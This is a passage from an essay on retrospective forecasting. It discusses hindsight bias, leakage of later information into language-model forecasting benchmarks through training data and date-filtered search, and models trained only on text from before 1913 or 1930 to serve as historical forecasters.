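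The essay concedes that a forecaster could build the known outcome into the theory, but it seems too quick to treat this as ordinary overfitting. Suppose a theory gave an event a 20 per cent chance and its rival gave it 10 per cent, so the event favours the theory by a factor of 2. If the theory's supporter doubles the odds without noticing, as Fischhoff's students did, the 20 per cent becomes 33 per cent and the factor becomes 3.3. New data would expose ordinary overfitting, but the Civil War cannot be repeated to provide them.

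One reader of the essay objected that a model suited to judging Napoleon might not suit Lincoln. Another asked what the exercise was for if it produced no testable predictions. In response, someone proposed using retrospective forecasts to decide which of two theories fits past events better, then having both theories forecast the future to see whether that theory does better there too. It would take a long series of these comparisons to show whether success on the past carries over.

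Market prices show what people expected at the time for only a few historical events. Confederate bonds traded in Amsterdam during the American Civil War, and their price implied a probability that the Confederacy would survive to repay them. The traders had no hindsight, though they may have been wrong about America.

### Testing language models on the past

A language model's training text stops at some date, called its knowledge cutoff. If it ends in June 2024, the model should contain nothing about the events of 2025, so researchers can ask it about hundreds of them and score the answers immediately. *WorldCup Arena* (2026) notes that almost all published tests of forecasting by language models are retrospective.

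Researchers usually score the answers with the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent gets 0.25.

These tests are valid only if there is no leakage of information from after the forecast date to the forecaster. A model's training text can be a source of leakage, so researchers who wanted to use older questions have tried telling a model to ignore everything it learned after a given date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this with nine models and 477 questions from forecasting tournaments. They compared questions settled before every model's cutoff with questions settled after all of them. Telling the models to use only knowledge from before 2023 removed 48 per cent of the gap in scores. By comparison, Fischhoff's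 students removed about 15 per cent of the shift when he asked them to ignore the outcome, though the two measures are different.

To check whether the newer questions were just harder, Li and colleagues looked at questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell after GPT-5.1's cutoff but before DeepSeek-V3.2's. DeepSeek-V3.2 did far better than GPT-5.1 on these, although it did slightly worse on questions from after both cutoffs.

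A model's written reasoning does not reveal the problem. Models trained to reason at length referred to later events in only about 1 per cent of their answers, but the gap between their scores on old and new questions was larger than for other models.

Forecasting systems usually search for information, and the results can also leak later knowledge. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched Google for evidence on 393 settled questions, using its date filter to exclude pages from after each question opened. For 71 per cent of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that date, and for 41 per cent, a page revealed the answer. On DuckDuckGo the figures were 81 and 55 per cent. One question from 2021 asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filter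 let through a missile database first published in 2017, whose owners had kept adding launches until 2023. It also let through a 2016 article with a sidebar about a launch in December 2023.

The table shows what the two kinds of leakage do to scores.

| Questions | What the model had | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | GPT-5.1, with training text that ended before the events | 0.204 |
| Late 2024 | DeepSeek-V3.2, with training text that covered the events | 0.136 |
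| 93 questions from 2025 | No search results | 0.244 |
| 93 questions from 2025 | Only pages free of later information | 0.242 |
| 93 questions from 2025 | Only pages with strong leaks | 0.108 |

El Lahib's team chose the 93 questions because at least one page revealed the answer to each one, so the table overstates the effect of leaks on an average question. But without leaks, the model was hardly better than someone who always answers 50 per cent.

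The choice of questions can also reveal the answers, because a test can include only questions that can already be marked. For example, a test in 2025 could include a question from 2021 on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so the question could be marked in 2025 only if the answer was "no". *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that at least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one well-known data set, and at least 10 per cent in another, had this flaw.

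Questions written after the event are worse, because their wording can reveal the answer. One data set built from news reports asks whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have asked in October. Paleka and colleagues judged that over 90 per cent of the set was too specific in this way, and simple programs that picked up on such patterns could answer more than 80 per cent of its yes-or-no questions correctly. Historians face the same problem when they ask whether a shooting in Sarajevo would start a European war, because naming the city gives away a good deal.

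### Keeping the future out

Researchers have several ways of reducing leakage, each with its own drawbacks. To limit leakage through the training text, Paleka and colleagues recommend using only events from after a model's release, or at least a few months after its stated cutoff. They prompted a version of GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2023. It replied that it had no knowledge of the meeting until a prompt gave its cutoff as November, and then it produced the correct date. The date may have been a guess, since newspapers had discussed the visit in October. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) reports a check from finance in which researchers gave a model only a company's name, its ticker and a date. The model often gave an answer for dates before its cutoff but rarely for later ones, which suggests that many of the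 earlier answers came from memory.

*OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) filters search results by date, then uses a second model to look for later information in the text. In an audit, 1.37 per cent of the remaining results still leaked later information. That rate is low, but a model in the test could read up to twenty results per question. If leaks were spread at random, a model that read all twenty would see at least one leak in about 24 per cent of questions.

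The second model never sees the question, which is a sensible precaution. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) criticises the rival system in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) for using a filter that reads both the question and its answer. What the filter removes can then depend on what happened, so the gaps may give forecasters a clue to the answer.

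An archive collected at the time avoids the problem of web pages changing later. *Hindcast* (2026) uses a fixed collection of Reddit posts from before each forecast date and scores models against both the outcome and the betting-market price on that date. Access to the posts improved the scores of eight of nine models, by up to 23 per cent. The posts helped with sport and awards, where people discussed facts, but hurt with entertainment, where they discussed rumours.

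The surest way to keep forecasters from knowing the answer is to ask before the event. *WorldCup Arena* did this with six models for all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup. The models scored 20 to 44 percentage points higher on questions about the whole tournament than on questions about single matches, but the test took 39 days and covers only one tournament.

### Models that stop in 1913 or 1930

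Tests on modern models can reach back only a year or two, so they are of little use for studying history. Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on old text alone. A pastcaster combines old facts with modern theories, but a model trained on text from before 1914 has learned only the theories of the time, so it resembles the traders in Amsterdam more than a modern historian.

Economic historians in Zurich and Cologne built Ranke-4B, one of the first families of large language models trained only on text from before a set date. The models are named after the historian Leopold von Ranke and have cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth explain that no instruction can make a modern model forget later events, just as a historian studying the Munich Agreement of 1938 cannot forget the war that followed.

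Two later projects have described their methods in detail. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which was trained on 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) dating from 1700 to 1913. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, which was trained on 260 billion tokens dating from no later than the end of 1930. Building such a model takes roughly these steps.

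1. Collect scanned books, newspapers, patents and court records from before the cutoff.
2. Clean the text. Scanning errors are so common that, for the same amount of computing, Levine and colleagues got only 30 per cent of the performance that carefully typed copies gave. Simple corrections raised this to 70 per cent.
3. Remove modern additions, such as library stamps and editors' introductions.
4. Train the model to continue the text.
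5. Teach it to answer questions.

The last step of training can reintroduce modern influences, because developers normally use examples written by modern people or models. For talkie, Levine and colleagues used etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides, but then had a modern model grade the answers, and an early version began to answer in bulleted lists like a modern chatbot. Luo and colleagues were stricter, requiring every word of an answer in their training examples to come from a passage written before 1914, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this".

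To check the cutoff, both groups measure how surprising a description of an event is to the model:

> surprise = −log₂(probability the model gives the text) / (length of the text in bytes)

Surprise rises for events after the cutoff, as expected, while a modern model's surprise stays flat across three centuries. Luo and colleagues also asked their own and other models about 1,744 events and had a modern model judge whether the answers showed real knowledge. The table gives the results under the looser of their two standards.

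| Model | Text ends | Size (billions of parameters) | Events before the cutoff recalled | Events after the cutoff recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 | 53.3% | 0.9% |

A model that recalls little will show few leaks however many its training text contains, so the last column is less reassuring than it looks. If TypewriterLM recalled leaked events as readily as legitimate ones, its text would cover about 3 per cent of the later events (0.6/20.3). Luo and colleagues traced two leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals that the library had dated by their first year of publication. The leaks in talkie are more serious for anyone studying the 1930s, since it can reproduce some facts about the Second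 World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

### What researchers have asked them

Levine and colleagues measured talkie's surprisal, or how improbable the model rates a text, on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times*. Surprisal rose for events after 1930, most sharply for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. They present this as an early attempt to measure how well a model anticipates the future. The result is hard to interpret because a sentence about a television broadcast would have high surprisal due to its vocabulary, even if the event were easy to foresee. A better test would compare two sentences with the same words, such as "Germany invades Poland" and "Poland invades Germany".

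Researchers have also studied whether these models can learn to write computer programs from examples (talkie can, a little) and how the meanings of words changed during industrialisation. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) studied how questioning a model with a 1930 cutoff affected people. The paper points out that researchers can check a model of a whole era only against sources from the period, such as opinion polls, which cover only the questions pollsters asked.

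Nobody seems to have tested a theory of history with one of these models yet. Göttlich and colleagues name forecasting elections among their aims, and Luo and colleagues list retrospective forecasting as future work. The closest example is a study by the economic historian Koschnick, which Göttlich and colleagues describe. It tests Joel Mokyr's theory that scientific knowledge and practical know-how reinforced each other before the Industrial Revolution, by measuring how similar publications and patents were between 1600 and 1800. The language models in that study only measure the similarity of texts and do not forecast anything, so their knowledge of later events matters less.

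A time-locked model could be most useful as a baseline. Someone with a theory of why the First World War broke out could ask a model with a 1913 cutoff for the probability of a general war within five years, and see whether the theory does better when applied to the same evidence. The theorist would still know about 1914, so the theory would need to be written as explicit rules that somebody else could apply.

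### Few tests, and one outcome each

Hundreds of questions about the same few years can amount to very few independent tests. Suppose that 100 questions about 2025 all depend on who wins the 2024 US election. Each has a 90 per cent chance of "yes" under one winner and 10 per cent under the other, and the election is a toss-up. A forecaster who accounts for both outcomes answers 50 per cent and gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. A gambler who assumes the first candidate will win answers 90 per cent to every question, and scores about 0.09 if right and 0.73 if wrong. The gambler does worse on average, but if several models gamble in different directions, one of them will top the ranking. Paleka and colleagues describe this problem and recommend testing from several starting dates.

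The problem is greater for a model with a 1913 cutoff, since most questions about the following decade depend on whether war breaks out. Forecasting from several starting dates requires a separate model for each date. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* describes a series with a new cutoff every month from 2013 to 2024, but there is much less text to train on for earlier centuries.

The surviving text is also a poor sample of what people thought. Nearly 98 per cent of TypewriterLM's training text comes from books in Harvard's library, weighted towards American publications, and none comes from sources in languages other than English. Most of it dates from before 1900, so the model's outlook is probably older than its cutoff suggests. A forecast of war from such a model would mostly reflect the views of nineteenth-century English-speaking authors, and would be poor evidence of what Serbian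 officers or Russian ministers expected in 1913.

Even a perfect model would face the difficulty that Fischhoff raised about the chance of nuclear war in the 1960s. Because the war did not happen, events refuted an estimate of 100 per cent, but nobody can show that zero, 7 per cent or 98.6 per cent is wrong. Researchers can check probabilities only over many separate questions or in a world they can rerun. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) asks language models about simulated worlds and replays each one from the same point to find how often an event occurs. One bias that appeared there also appeared in forecasts of real measles cases, so the simulations can reveal faults that matter outside them. They cannot supply the probability of a war in 1914, because nobody has a simulation of Europe in 1913 good enough to replay.
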